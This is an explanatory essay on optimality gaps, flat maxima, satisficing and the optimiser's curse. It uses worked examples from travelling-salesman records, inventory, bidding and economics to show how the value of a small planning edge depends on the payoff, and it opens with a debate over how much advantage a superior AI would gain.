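# The strategic value of small optimality gaps in competition and conflict

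## What an optimality gap is and how its value depends on the payoff

Planning problems often have far more possible answers than anyone could examine. A courier with fifteen parcels can visit the stops in more than a trillion different orders. The essay *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* gives other everyday examples, such as timetabling exams, seating wedding guests, and packing a suitcase under a weight limit. People, companies and computer programs therefore mostly act on plans that are good but not optimal. The *optimality gap* is how far the chosen plan's value falls short of the best possible plan's value, usually expressed as a percentage.

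Some writers on artificial intelligence argue that because such problems are intractable, even a vastly superior intelligence would have much less of an advantage than people fear. One example is Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*. Others, including the essayist Gwern in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, reply that small advantages can decide contests.

### Measuring the gap

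Suppose the shortest round through a delivery van's stops is 100 kilometres long and the driver's usual round is 103. The absolute gap is 3 kilometres and the relative gap is 3%. For any quantity the planner wants to minimize, if a plan's value is C and the lowest possible value is B, the absolute gap is C − B and the relative gap is (C − B)/B. For a quantity the planner wants to maximize, such as profit, the absolute gap is the best possible value minus the value achieved, and the relative gap is that difference divided by the best possible value.

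Conventions differ over the denominator. *Introduction and Concepts*, the opening chapter of a textbook on optimisation problems in which some decisions must be whole numbers, divides by the larger of the two values, which makes the van's gap 3/103, or 2.9%. The choice hardly matters when gaps are this small, but it does when they are large. A round of 200 kilometres has a gap of 100% under the first convention and 50% under the second.

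A much larger route gives a real example of a gap. In December 2024 Keld Helsgaun, a computer scientist at Roskilde University, received a table of estimated walking times between 81,998 bars in South Korea. He had to find the quickest round trip through all of them, an instance of the travelling salesman problem. According to the University of Waterloo's *korea81998 Computation*, Helsgaun reported a tour of 15,399,990 seconds within an hour. The next day he merged 47 tours into one of 15,386,177 seconds, and within about three months he and his collaborators had proved that no quicker tour exists. The one-hour answer therefore had an absolute gap of 13,813 seconds, a little under four hours in a walk of 178 days, and a relative gap of about 0.09%.

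Helsgaun had the best possible tour on the second day but could not yet know it was the best. Proving this took the team roughly 44 years of processor time, spread over many machines. For larger problems, a proof may never be found, and the planner then has only a limit on how far the solution could be from the best one. The University of Waterloo's *World TSP* describes a tour by Helsgaun through nearly two million places. A separate calculation gives a lower bound on the length of every possible tour, and Helsgaun's is 0.0471% longer than that bound. His true gap could therefore be anything from zero to 0.0471%. Commercial planning software reports the same kind of figure as an "optimality gap". The textbook chapter calls this name slightly misleading because the figure is a worst-case estimate of the distance to the optimum, not the distance itself.

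A second reason for caution about small percentages is *noise*, which means everything that affects an outcome other than the quality of the decisions. The University of Waterloo's *Shortest-possible walking tour to 81,998 bars in South Korea* makes clear that the Korean tour is optimal for the times in the table, which a routing program estimated. On an actual walk, rain, red lights and closed footpaths could easily add or remove more than four hours over 178 days. The worse tour would still be slower on average, but noise can make the difference impossible to see in any single trip.

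### Why planners accept a gap

The travelling salesman problem is *NP-hard*. Nobody knows an algorithm that efficiently finds the exact optimum in every case of such a problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. An algorithm counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, whereas the running time of every known exact method grows exponentially in the worst case. The belief rests on P ≠ NP, an unproven conjecture that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch (2019), in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, published a poll in which 109 of 124 respondents (88%) accepted it. If they are right, no algorithm for an NP-hard problem can find optimal solutions quickly for every instance, so a planner has to give up optimality, speed or generality (Williamson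 and Shmoys, 2011, *An Introduction to Approximation Algorithms*). Hardness describes the worst cases in a class of problems, and other cases can still be solved. The team found the best Korean tour even though the number of possible tours has more than 367,000 digits.

A planner who gives up exactness can sometimes still have an approximation guarantee, which is a proof that a fast algorithm will return, on every instance, a plan within a stated factor of the best one. In 1976 Nicos Christofides gave an algorithm whose tours are never more than 3/2 times the shortest possible length, provided that a detour through a third place never shortens a trip. For the special case in which distance means the number of links between two points in a network, *Approximating graphic TSP by b-matchings* (Gupta, Sohrabi and Tuncel, 2026) reports a factor of 89/64, or about 1.39, the first improvement in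 fourteen years on the previous 7/5. Some problems permit a guarantee as close to 1 as the planner likes, though the running time may climb steeply; for others, getting closer than a certain factor is NP-hard. These factors are worst-case limits rather than predictions. A guarantee of 1.39 allows a tour 39% too long on some instances, while Helsgaun's program, which searches by trial and improvement and has no comparable guarantee, came within 0.09% on the Korean instance in an hour.

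### Distance to the optimum, edge and reward

Suppose two couriers serve the same stops, one using a route 3% longer than the shortest possible and the other using a route 5% longer. These percentages are their optimality gaps. The *edge* is the difference in decision quality between the two rivals, here two percentage points in favour of the first. The edge would still be two points if their routes were 40% and 42% too long, even though both routes would be bad. If both were 10% too long, there would be no edge.

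What the couriers earn also depends on the *payoff function*, the rule that turns the quality of a decision into reward. If the customer pays a fixed fee for every parcel that arrives before six o'clock, and both couriers finish by four, they collect the same fees and differ only in what they spend on fuel. If the customer plans to keep whichever courier finishes first and dismiss the other, one of them could lose the job over the same two points.

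A small gap limits how much better any rival's plan can be. Let M > 0 be the best value that any plan could achieve, and suppose that one agent's plan is worth at least (1 − ε)M, where ε is its largest possible gap. A rival's plan is worth at most M, so the ratio of the rival's value to the agent's is at most M/((1 − ε)M) = 1/(1 − ε).

For a gap of 5%, the ratio is 1/0.95, or about 1.053, so the rival can do at most 5.3% better, regardless of its intelligence or computing power. With a gap of 1%, the rival can do at most about 1.01% better, and with a gap of 50%, it can at most double the agent's result. For costs, if an agent spends 5% more than the minimum, a perfect rival can undercut it by 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

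The bound is exact, but it holds only if both sides face the same problem with the same options. An agent that finds a new option has a different M. *Complexity no Bar to AI* gives the example of a warehouse robot that may be worse than a human worker at navigating until the operator paints white lines or fixes barcode tags on the floor. A planner who had perfected routes for the old warehouse would have a gap of zero in the old problem but could still lose to the operator who marked the floor.

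The bound also applies only to the quantity used to measure the gap. A plan within 5% of the best on fuel need not be within 5% of the best on profit, and it may be much further from the best on the chance of keeping a customer. Much of the disagreement over small gaps is about how the measured value translates into reward.

### One saving under three payoffs

Suppose an organisation has an income of 100 and costs of 97. A better plan cuts those costs by 2%, or 1.94, to 95.06, which we assume for simplicity is the lowest any plan could reach. The saving is worth 1.94 whoever makes it, before subtracting the cost of finding the plan.

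If the organisation is a public agency with no rival and a budget of 100 for vaccinating every child in a district, the only benefit of the better plan is a 2% saving, which the agency can return or spend on something else. Its main task was an *absolute goal*, one whose success does not depend on how well anyone else does, and it would have reached that goal under the old plan too.

A firm with revenue of 100 and costs of 97 has a profit of 3. If a better plan cuts its costs by 2%, profit rises to 4.94, a gain of about 65%. The percentage gain in profit is the percentage saving multiplied by the ratio of costs to profit, which here is about 32. At a firm with costs of 50 and a profit of 50, the same 2% saving would raise profit by only 2%. *Complexity no Bar to AI* argues that removing the last 1–2% of inefficiency from planning would be a major advantage for shipping companies, because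 their profit margins are only a few percent of revenue. The essay offers this as an illustration and cites no company that achieved it. The 65% gain assumes that the firm keeps what it saves. If every competitor finds the same plan and prices fall by 1.94, customers get the benefit and profit returns to 3.

The 65% improvement is consistent with the ceiling on a rival's gain when the gap is measured in profit. The old plan earned 3 where 4.94 was possible, which is a gap of 39%. With ε = 0.39, 1/(1 − ε) is about 1.65, which matches the improvement the firm obtained. The same plan was only about 2% more expensive than the best one, so it was close to optimal in cost but far from optimal in profit.

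Now suppose two firms bid for a single contract that goes to the lower price, and each adds 3 to its costs. If both have costs of 97, they tie at 100. If one of them finds the better plan, it can bid 98.06 and win the contract. This is a *rank-based payoff*, a reward that depends on doing better than rivals, regardless of absolute quality. A saving of 0.01 would also have won the contract, instead of the full 1.94. But the saving would not have helped the firm win if a third firm had bid 90, and it would have been unnecessary if the only other bid had been 110. A small saving decides the award when the bids are close, as this example assumes.

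Real bidders also have to estimate their costs, and errors in those estimates add noise to their bids. Suppose each firm's bid strays from its intended level by an independent, normally distributed error. When the error has a standard deviation of 1, the firm with the better plan wins about 91% of the time. When the standard deviation is 5, it wins about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if it had no edge. So the edge of 1.94 is close to decisive in the first case and a modest advantage in the second, although the plans and the prize are the same.

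All three cases assume that a better decision cuts costs by 2%. Near an optimum, the saving is often smaller, because many problems have a flat maximum, a region where even sizeable changes in the decision change the payoff very little.

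## The flat maximum: why many near-optimal choices cost almost nothing

A shop sells 1,000 bags of coffee a year. Each delivery costs $20, however many bags arrive, and keeping a bag in stock for a year costs $4. If the shop orders 100 bags at a time, it pays $200 for ten deliveries and another $200 to store an average of 50 bags. This total of $400 is the lowest possible. An order of 120 bags, which is 20% too large, raises the total to only $406.67, a gap of 1.7%.

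### Why the loss grows with the square of the error

Let V(x) be the value of choosing x, and suppose that the best choice, x*, lies somewhere inside the range of options. If V is smooth, its slope at x* must be zero. With a positive slope, a slightly larger x would do better, and with a negative slope, a slightly smaller one would. For a small error δ in the decision, the value is approximately

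V(x* + δ) ≈ V(x*) + V′(x*)δ + ½V″(x*)δ².

The middle term vanishes because the slope V′(x*) is zero, so the loss is about ½|V″(x*)|δ², or half the curvature times the square of the error. Economists call this a second-order loss, whereas a first-order loss is proportional to the error itself. Halving the error reduces a second-order loss by about three-quarters.

The coffee shop's problem fits the standard model of order quantities. With yearly demand D, a cost K per delivery and a storage cost h per unit per year, ordering Q units at a time costs KD/Q + hQ/2 a year. The best quantity is √(2KD/h), at which delivery and storage cost the same amount. Ordering x times the best quantity divides the delivery cost by x and multiplies the storage cost by x, so the total becomes (x + 1/x)/2 times the minimum. An order 20% too large costs 1.7% more than the minimum, and one 50% too large costs 8.3%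 more. Orders that are too small by the same percentage cost more, because the number of deliveries rises quickly as orders shrink. An order 20% too small costs 2.5% more than the minimum, and one 50% too small costs 25% more. These percentages leave out the price of the coffee, which is the same whatever the order size.

For probability forecasts, the squared-error formula can be exact. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p but reports r. One widely used rule awards 1 − (1 − r)² points if it rains and 1 − r² if it stays dry. The expected score works out at

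1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Reporting honestly maximizes the expected score, since the last term is zero when r = p, but misreporting by 0.1 lowers the expected score by only 0.01. A forecaster who believes that the chance of rain is 70% can expect 0.79 points for saying so and 0.78 for saying 80%. Someone who always says 50% without checking the weather would still expect 0.75.

### Payoffs as weak instructions

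This flatness creates a problem for anyone who uses rewards to steer behaviour. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, examined it in experiments on seeing and hearing. An experimenter cannot observe what a subject saw or heard, so many experimenters pay for correct answers and assume that a subject who wants the money will answer as well as possible. But if careless answers earn nearly as much as careful ones, the subject has little reason to take care.

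Besides probability reports under the squared-error rule, the two psychologists analysed a task in which the subject says which of two stimuli is brighter. The subject earns one cent for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. The best strategy is to name the first stimulus whenever the chance that it is brighter exceeds one half. If all levels of confidence are equally common, a subject who sets this cutoff anywhere between one quarter and three quarters loses at most about 8% of the best attainable earnings. A subject who picks a new cutoff at random on every trial loses no more than 12%.

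Those percentages make the task look slightly flatter than it is. Tossing a coin earns half a cent per trial and the best strategy earns three quarters of a cent, so judgement can add at most a quarter of a cent. A cutoff at one quarter loses 25% of that quarter cent. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards recognized this problem and suggested measuring losses against the range between careless and optimal play.

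Their third case was a listening task, in which the subject hears noise and says whether it contains a tone. The subject needs a criterion for how tone-like the sound must be before answering yes. They estimated that setting this criterion a full standard deviation away from the best one costs about 10% of earnings or less. They also considered a listener whose criterion wanders from trial to trial. If it wanders enough to make the listener's measured sensitivity 30% too low, the listener loses less than 10% of earnings, or at most 0.08 of a cent per trial. But the experimenter may then record a sensitivity of 1.4 for someone whose true figure is 2.0, which is a large error.

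The paper concludes that payoffs are a weak way to instruct subjects, who lose little by departing from the best response. Raising the stakes makes each mistake cost more in cents but leaves the percentage loss unchanged. The paper is a mathematical analysis and acknowledges that it has little evidence on how people actually respond to flat payoffs. It still conjectures that the world functions despite so much bad decision-making because large mistakes usually reduce expected value only slightly. It also cautions that 1% of a very large decision is still a very large sum.

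### Formulas with the wrong weights

Prediction gives better evidence because a researcher can compare a crude formula's forecasts with what happened. A linear model predicts an outcome by multiplying each piece of information by a weight and adding the results. Regression, the usual method, finds the weights that best fit a sample of past cases. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) asked how much accuracy a linear model loses when its weights are far from the best ones.

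He drew on five comparisons he had made with his colleague Bernard Corrigan. In one, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 personality-test scores to judge which of 861 psychiatric patients would be diagnosed with psychosis and which with neurosis. In two others, students at the University of Illinois and the University of Oregon tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 Illinois graduate students from ten measures. In the fourth, the predictors of later faculty ratings of graduate students at Oregon were test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's college. In the last, an artificial task, subjects estimated the "value" of ellipses, which the experimenters had computed from size, shape and greyness.

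For each dataset, Dawes and Corrigan put the predictors on a common scale and fixed in advance whether each should count for or against the outcome. They then generated 10,000 formulas with random weights and also tried equal weights. The correlations between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect, were as follows.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases | Best weights for the sample |
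|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Grades, Illinois judges | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Grades, Oregon judges | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Value of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | not reported | 0.97 |

Equal weights did better than the average judge in every dataset, and even random weights matched or beat the average judge. Dawes attributed this to what von Winterfeldt and Edwards called the flat maximum, meaning that weights near the best ones give almost the same predictions. The diagnosis data fit that explanation less well than the others, because equal weights reached only 0.34 where 0.46 was possible.

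In the grade and faculty-rating data, equal weights also beat regression on new cases. Regression fits its weights partly to chance patterns in the sample that do not recur, so when the best weights are uncertain, trying to match them exactly can do more harm than ignoring them. According to Dawes, regression needs roughly 15 or 20 observations per predictor to beat equal weights on new cases. Regression won in the diagnosis study, which had nearly 80 patients per predictor, while the Illinois data had nine students per predictor. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, in a passage quoted by John D. Cook, that equal-weight formulas are "often superior".

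The result requires that the formula use relevant predictors and count each in the right direction. The predictors should also not be negatively correlated. Dawes notes that the sums X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated, so swapping the weights changes little. But if X and Y had equal variances and a correlation of −0.8, the two sums would be uncorrelated. Someone choosing between cars that are either fast or cheap is closer to this case, so the choice depends heavily on the weights.

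### What a planner can do with the slack

Flatness makes it hard for researchers to tell which of two models is right, since very different models fit almost equally well. But Lovie and Lovie saw it as an advantage in *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986). If several systems predict about equally well, an organisation can choose the one that is cheapest to build or easiest for its staff to use. Their examples were scoring systems for credit applications and for the risk of sudden infant death. A score that a health visitor can add up without a computer may be more useful than a formula that predicts very slightly better.

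Agricultural economists found the same pattern in fertiliser trials. When a wheat farmer applies more nitrogen near the most profitable rate, the extra cost nearly equals the extra revenue from the larger harvest. In *Thinking like an economist 24*, David Pannell recalls learning this as a student from a 1975 article by Jock Anderson, who thought that his profession had always known it. But Jardine, who took part in the same debate, reported that agronomists reacted to the flat profit curves with "complete disbelief, blank incomprehension, incipient terror".

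Pannell illustrates the point with lime, which farmers spread to make soil less acidic. In one modelled case from Western Australia, the most profitable rate was 2.7 tonnes per hectare, but any rate from 1.8 to 4.3 tonnes came within 5% of the maximum payoff. A farmer could cut the rate by a third when cash was short, or raise it by more than half, and lose little profit. Using no lime would have been far worse. Pannell also doubts that 2.7 is the true optimum, given the measurement error and guesswork behind such a curve. The exact peak is hard to locate because payoffs near it are so similar, but that similarity also means a farmer loses little by missing it.

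The slack can also protect a player from an opponent. *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?* describes a model by Fudenberg and Levine in which players choose at random among nearly equally good options. They earn slightly less than the optimum but are much harder for a cleverer opponent to exploit.

Satisficing is the practice of stopping at the first plan that is good enough. On a flat maximum, a planner who does this usually loses little value.

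### Where the optimum is not flat

The derivation assumed that the optimum lies inside the range, not at its edge. Suppose instead that a factory earns $5 on each unit and can make at most 1,000 units a week. Its best plan is to run at full capacity, where profit is still rising with output. Because the slope there is not zero, the loss is first-order, and making 10% too few units loses 10% of the income.

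Smoothness can fail too. To waste as little time as possible, a traveller should reach the platform just before the train leaves. Arriving ten minutes early wastes ten minutes, but arriving one minute late may waste an hour. Similarly, a lorry loaded 1% above its legal weight limit may not be allowed on the road. Uncertainty smooths out such jumps. If traffic makes the journey time unpredictable, leaving home a minute later only raises the chance of missing the train, so the expected time lost again varies smoothly around a best departure time. The flat region narrows as the journey becomes more predictable.

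Errors that do little harm individually may do a lot of harm together. Suppose ten departments share a budget, and the penalty for missing it in either direction is the square of the total error. If one department overspends by 1, the penalty is 1. If all ten do, the total error is 10 and the penalty is 100, ten times the sum of the penalties for each error alone. If each department were instead equally likely to overspend or underspend by 1, independently of the others, the errors would tend to cancel and the expected penalty would be 10. The total loss therefore depends heavily on whether the errors have a common cause, such as a shared forecast that is too optimistic.

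Finally, calculus does not help when the options do not form a continuum. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards limited their claim to choices that vary continuously or in closely spaced steps. With only a few options, changing the weights on different aims either leaves the choice unchanged or switches it to a different option. Dawes describes how researchers helped the Denver police choose a new bullet by rating the candidates on stopping power and risk of injury. All but eight bullets were inferior to some other candidate, so any sensible weighting would have picked one of those eight. The mathematics does not ensure that the second-best of the eight is nearly as good as the best.

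Most NP-hard planning problems are of this discrete kind. Tours of a set of cities don't vary continuously, so there is no derivative to equal zero at the shortest one. Many tours may be almost as short, and a good search program may find one quickly, but this depends on the particular problem, and someone has to search to find out. A tour's optimality gap also already measures the loss of value, so a tour that is 3% too long loses the full 3%, not the square of it.

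### From a small loss to its consequences

Near a flat maximum, a large error in the decision causes only a small loss of value. Whether that loss is harmless depends on its later effects.

Pannell's figure for lime is a percentage of gross margin, which is revenue minus the costs that vary with the crop, such as seed and lime. The farmer must still pay for rent and machinery out of that margin. If they take up 90% of it, losing 5% of the gross margin halves the farmer's profit, for the same reason that a 2% cut in costs raised the thin-margin firm's profit by 65%.

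Flatness also tends to narrow the gap in performance between rivals. If one coffee shop orders 10% too much at a time and its competitor orders 20% too much, their ordering and storage costs are 0.5% and 1.7% above the minimum. The competitor's error is twice as large, but it gives the first shop an edge of only 1.2 percentage points. When customers care about many things besides price, other differences between the shops may outweigh an edge that small. But when a prize goes to whoever does better, a small edge can decide the winner because the rivals are so close.

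### Small for the chooser, large for everyone else

The slope at an optimum is zero only for the payoff that the chooser is maximizing. Other people's payoffs may still be rising or falling steeply there. In 1985 the economists George Akerlof and Janet Yellen built a theory of business cycles on this difference. They called behaviour near-rational if the person or firm suffers only a second-order loss compared with making the best choice.

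Suppose a lake has a single boat operator, who sells 102 − p tickets a day at a price of p dollars and spends $2 on each passenger. The most profitable price is $52. Demand then weakens, so that the operator can sell only 98 − p tickets. The best price is now $50, which would bring in 48 passengers and a profit of $2,304 a day. If the operator keeps the price at $52, 46 passengers come and the profit is $2,300. Keeping the old price costs the operator $4 a day, or less than 0.2% of the profit, but it costs the public $94, counting both the higher price for those who still come and the lost benefit to those who stay away.

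If demand had weakened half as much, the best price would have been $51, and keeping the old price would have cost the operator $1 and the public $48.50. Halving the error cuts the operator's loss to a quarter but the public's only to about a half, so the public's loss grows relative to the operator's as the error shrinks. The difference arises because $50 was the best price for the operator, while passengers would gain from any reduction.

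Akerlof and Yellen applied the reasoning to a whole economy. If the money supply fell by a small fraction, ε, and every firm cut its prices and wages by the same fraction, the remaining money would buy as many goods as before, and output and employment would not change. But if some firms kept their prices and wages the same, each would miss its best choice by an amount proportional to ε and lose profit in proportion to ε². The general price level would then fall by less than the money supply, so people could afford less, and sales and employment would fall in proportion to ε. If ε is 1%, ε² is 0.01%. Firms could therefore have very little reason to correct a mistake that puts people out of work when many firms make it at once.

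The argument depends on profits varying smoothly with the price a firm sets. In a perfectly competitive market they do not, because a firm that charges slightly more than its rivals loses all its customers. Akerlof and Yellen therefore assumed that firms have some power over their prices and that workers' effort depends on their wages, so that profits vary smoothly with the wage as well. *Demand disturbances and aggregate fluctuations* reaches a similar conclusion for competitive markets by looking at quantities. If some firms follow a rule of hiring and producing more when demand rises, the rule costs them little, but changes in demand then affect the output of the whole economy.

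A second-order loss explains why a firm might tolerate an error, but it does not show that firms do. The tolerance also has a limit, since a shock of 20% costs an inattentive firm about 400 times as much as a shock of 1%. For small shocks, however, an agent's own loss is a poor guide to how much its error matters to others.

A small departure from the best price can reduce a competitor's income more than one's own. Suppose two publishers sell digital maps that cost nothing to copy, and each sells 12 − 2p + q hundred copies a month, where p is its own price in dollars and q is its rival's. When both charge $4, each earns $3,200, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. If one of them drops its price to $3.60, its own income falls by 1%, to $3,168, while its rival's falls by 5%, to $3,040, until the rival responds. The publisher that cut its price loses $32 but earns $128 more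 than its rival, so it would win the support of an investor who had promised to back whichever publisher earned more that month.

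## Absolute and shared goals, where a good-enough plan succeeds

Suppose no investor were comparing the two map publishers, and each only needed $3,000 a month to pay its bills. Both would have met that goal before and after the price cut, since the lowest income in the example was $3,040.

Whether a plan meets an absolute goal depends on how far the requirement lies below the best possible result. Let M be the value of the best plan and R the value that the planner needs. A plan with an optimality gap of ε is worth (1 − ε)M, so it succeeds if

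ε ≤ 1 − R/M.

The planner's slack is the difference between the best possible value and the value the goal requires. If the goal requires 80% of the best possible value, any plan with a gap of up to 20% succeeds, but if it requires 99%, a plan with a gap of 2% fails.

### Stopping the search

Herbert Simon introduced the term satisficing in the 1950s and described it in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978). A decision maker who doesn't know all the options has to search for them, and a satisficer stops at the first option that reaches an aspiration, the level set in advance as good enough.

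This differs from optimising under search costs, where the searcher works out how long to keep looking. Suppose a house seller receives one offer a week, equally likely to be anywhere from $200,000 to $300,000, and each week of waiting costs $2,000. If she turns down $280,000, the next offer has a 20% chance of being higher, by $10,000 on average. The expected gain of $2,000 equals the cost of waiting, so her best policy is to accept the first offer of at least $280,000. She then keeps $280,000 on average after waiting costs. A seller who decides that $260,000 is enough would sell sooner and keep $275,000 on average, a gap of 1.8%.

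Both sellers use a threshold, but the first can calculate hers only if she knows the range of offers and the cost of waiting. The economist George Stigler analysed shopping for a used car in this way in 1961. Simon objected that people often face decisions too complex for them to estimate what they would gain or lose by searching longer. A satisficer doesn't need those estimates. She can adjust her aspiration with experience, raising it when good options are plentiful and lowering it when they are scarce. Simon accepted that this might lead to the same choices as optimal search in the long run.

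*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022) surveys more than 60 years of research on the practice. It concludes that satisficing usually does worse than optimising when the probabilities are known, but can do better when they are not or when the best option is too hard to compute. One example is the online used-car market, where nearly all dealers start with a high price and lower it at fixed intervals until the car sells.

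### Choosing the plan that tolerates the most error

*What Makes a Good Decision?* (Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso, 2010) recommends *robust satisficing* when several plans look good enough but the planner's estimates of all of them may be wrong. The planner decides what outcome would be acceptable, then picks the plan that would still deliver it under the widest range of errors in the estimates. For example, someone saving for retirement might ask which investments would produce $1 million under the widest range of conditions, instead of which have the highest expected return.

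Suppose an aid agency must get food to a camp within ten days. If rainfall matches the forecast, lorries will take five days by the mountain road and seven by the main road. Each 10% of rain above the forecast adds two days on the mountain road but half a day on the main road. Lorries can meet the deadline with up to 25% more rain than forecast on the mountain road and up to 60% more on the main road, so a robust satisficer would choose the main road. If the deadline were seven days, the mountain road would be more robust, because any extra rain would make lorries on the main road late.

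Simon recommended satisficing because people have limited time and computing ability. Schwartz and his co-authors argue that robust satisficing would be right even for someone without those limits, because calculation cannot supply probabilities that nobody has grounds to assign. They also distinguish robust satisficing from minimax, the rule of choosing the plan with the best worst case. Minimax requires the planner to identify the worst case, and it protects against disaster without necessarily making a good outcome more likely.

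They argue that a planner can compare robustness without using probabilities. This works for the two roads because rain threatens both. If rain threatened one road and a drivers' strike the other, the agency would find it hard to choose without some idea of which was more likely.

### Sharing 98% of the best possible total

In a common-interest setting, everyone gains from the same result. Suppose two farmers who share a canal equally could earn $100,000 between them under the best watering schedule, but use one that brings in $98,000. Each gets $49,000 instead of $50,000. The missing $2,000 is the value of crops that nobody grew, so it doesn't go to a rival, as a contract does when the rival bids lower.

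Unlike in competition, one farmer's edge in planning ability also benefits the other. If the better planner finds the ideal schedule, both earn an extra $1,000.

Following the same plan may matter more to the farmers than having the best one. The canal might have two schedules that each yield $98,000, one watering the upper fields at night and the lower fields by day, and the other doing the reverse. If each farmer follows the schedule that assigns their own field to the day, both will open their gates at the same time and may run short of water.

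### The last 3,538 kilometres of a world tour

The University of Waterloo's world tour, which links 1,904,711 places, is an extreme example of a plan that is good enough for almost any purpose. Yuichi Nagata found the shortest known version in October 2025. It is about 7,515,756 kilometres long, 44 metres shorter than the record Helsgaun set in 2021. No tour can be shorter than about 7,512,218 kilometres, a bound established in 2007, so the shortest possible tour would save at most 3,538 kilometres, or about 0.05%. An aircraft flying Nagata's tour nonstop at 800 kilometres an hour would take about 391 days, and the shortest possible tour would save less than four and a half hours.

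A smaller tour gives some idea of what closing the gap might cost. In September 2020, researchers began looking for the shortest route past 57,912 Dutch monuments. After three days they had a tour 502 metres longer than the optimum of 20,253 kilometres. According to the University of Waterloo, finding the optimal tour and proving it optimal took about 97 years of processor time. At an assumed price of 3 cents per processor-hour, that is about $25,000. If each kilometre saved were worth a dollar, someone would have to travel the optimal route about 50,000 times to recover the money.

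Sometimes the extra computation doesn't shorten the tour. For a tour of 49,687 British pubs, the University of Waterloo estimates the total computing time at about 250 processor-years, but Helsgaun's program had already found the best tour before work began on the proof that it was the shortest. The world tour has 33 times as many stops as the Dutch one, though size is only a rough guide to difficulty. The Korean tour had more stops than the Dutch one but took less than half as much processor time.

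A tiny gap can still be worth closing when a lot of money is involved. A parcel company that spends $10 billion a year on deliveries would save $5 million by cutting that cost by 0.05%. But it only saves that money if the improvement in the model also holds on real routes. The world tour's distances are calculated as if the Earth were a perfect sphere, but the Earth's radius is about 0.3% larger at the equator than at the poles. That difference is several times the remaining gap, so the shortest tour on the sphere may not be the shortest on the Earth.

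### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

According to Simon, a planner can find either the best plan for a simplified world or a satisfactory plan for a more realistic one, and neither approach is always better. He and his colleagues had taken the first approach in their work on factory production. They assumed that costs rise with the square of certain quantities, which made the best production rule easy to compute. The rule was optimal for the factory in the model but at best satisfactory for a real one.

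The plan with the highest score in a model also tends to be worth less than its score. Suppose three plans are all worth exactly 100, and the planner's estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the three estimates will average about 101.7, so a planner who picks that plan will, on average, expect about 1.7% more than it is worth. With 30 such plans, the highest estimate would average about 104, as Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains.

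The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimiser's curse* in 2006. Their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) shows that it also occurs when one plan really is better. If the three plans were worth 98, 100 and 102, with the same errors in the estimates, the planner would choose the best one 73% of the time. The chosen plan would still turn out worse than its estimate by about 1.1 on average. The original paper gave less than half this figure because of an error in the simulation.

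The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an inflated estimate and does not mean the planner chose badly. When all the estimates are equally reliable, the plan with the highest one is still the best bet. When their reliability differs, correcting for the curse can change the choice. Suppose plans of this kind are worth 100 on average, with a standard deviation of 2. One plan has an estimate of 104 with a standard error of 4, and another has an estimate of 102 with a standard error of 1. The standard Bayesian correction pulls each estimate towards 100, and pulls less reliable estimates further. The first estimate falls to 100.8 and the second to 101.6, so the second plan is the better choice.

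The size of the curse depends on how the errors are related. If fuel costs 5% more than a model assumes and every route uses about the same amount of fuel, all the routes will cost more than predicted, but their ranking will hardly change. Errors that favour some plans over others cause the damage, because an optimiser that searches millions of plans will tend to find the ones whose value the model overestimates. Testing the chosen plan on new data helps. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several corrections and reports that cross-fitting, which uses separate parts of the data to choose an option and to value it, works best when the options are similar.

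### When 99% is a failure

In Simon's simplest model of satisficing, an outcome is worth 1 if it reaches the aspiration and 0 if it does not. Most optimality gaps are therefore harmless when the aspiration is easy to reach, but when it is very demanding, a small shortfall reduces the value to 0, even without a rival.

Suppose an exam timetable must satisfy 1,000 conditions, each requiring that two particular exams not overlap. A timetable that satisfies 99% of them has ten clashes, and the school cannot use it. The optimality gap does not measure this failure, because it compares the values of plans that satisfy every condition. Approximation also helps less here, since finding any timetable without clashes can be NP-hard. A slightly better planner might find one when another planner finds none.

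Some designs have so little margin that a small inefficiency uses up most of it. Suppose a simple single-stage rocket weighs 500 tonnes at launch, of which 460 tonnes are fuel, 30 tonnes are structure and 10 tonnes are payload. The speed it gains is

Δv = v ln(m₀/m₁),

where v is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ the mass at launch and m₁ the mass once the fuel is gone. If a poorer engine design makes the exhaust 1% slower, the rocket can reach the same speed only if m₁ falls from 40 tonnes to about 39. The structure still weighs 30 tonnes, so the payload drops from 10 tonnes to 9, a loss of 10%. A satellite weighing 9.5 tonnes would no longer reach orbit. If the exhaust were 10% slower, the rocket could carry only about 0.2 tonnes.

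Deadlines can have the same effect. If an organ for transplant must arrive within 600 minutes and the fastest route takes 590, the slack is 10/590, or 1.7%. A route 2% slower than the best would arrive almost two minutes late. But time spent searching for a better route also counts against the deadline. A traveller who had to leave for Korea within the week would have been better off taking Helsgaun's second-day tour than waiting for the proof.

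### When partners disagree about the shares

People who want the same project to succeed may still disagree about how to divide its budget or its rewards. In the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's playgrounds, which the school board and the public works department ran jointly. The heads of the two agencies seemed to agree on the aims of the programme, but they argued constantly over how to split spending between maintenance and supervising children's play. Neither could measure what an extra dollar would achieve in either use. One saw a playground mainly as a green space in a crowded city, and the other as a place for children to play together with adult help.

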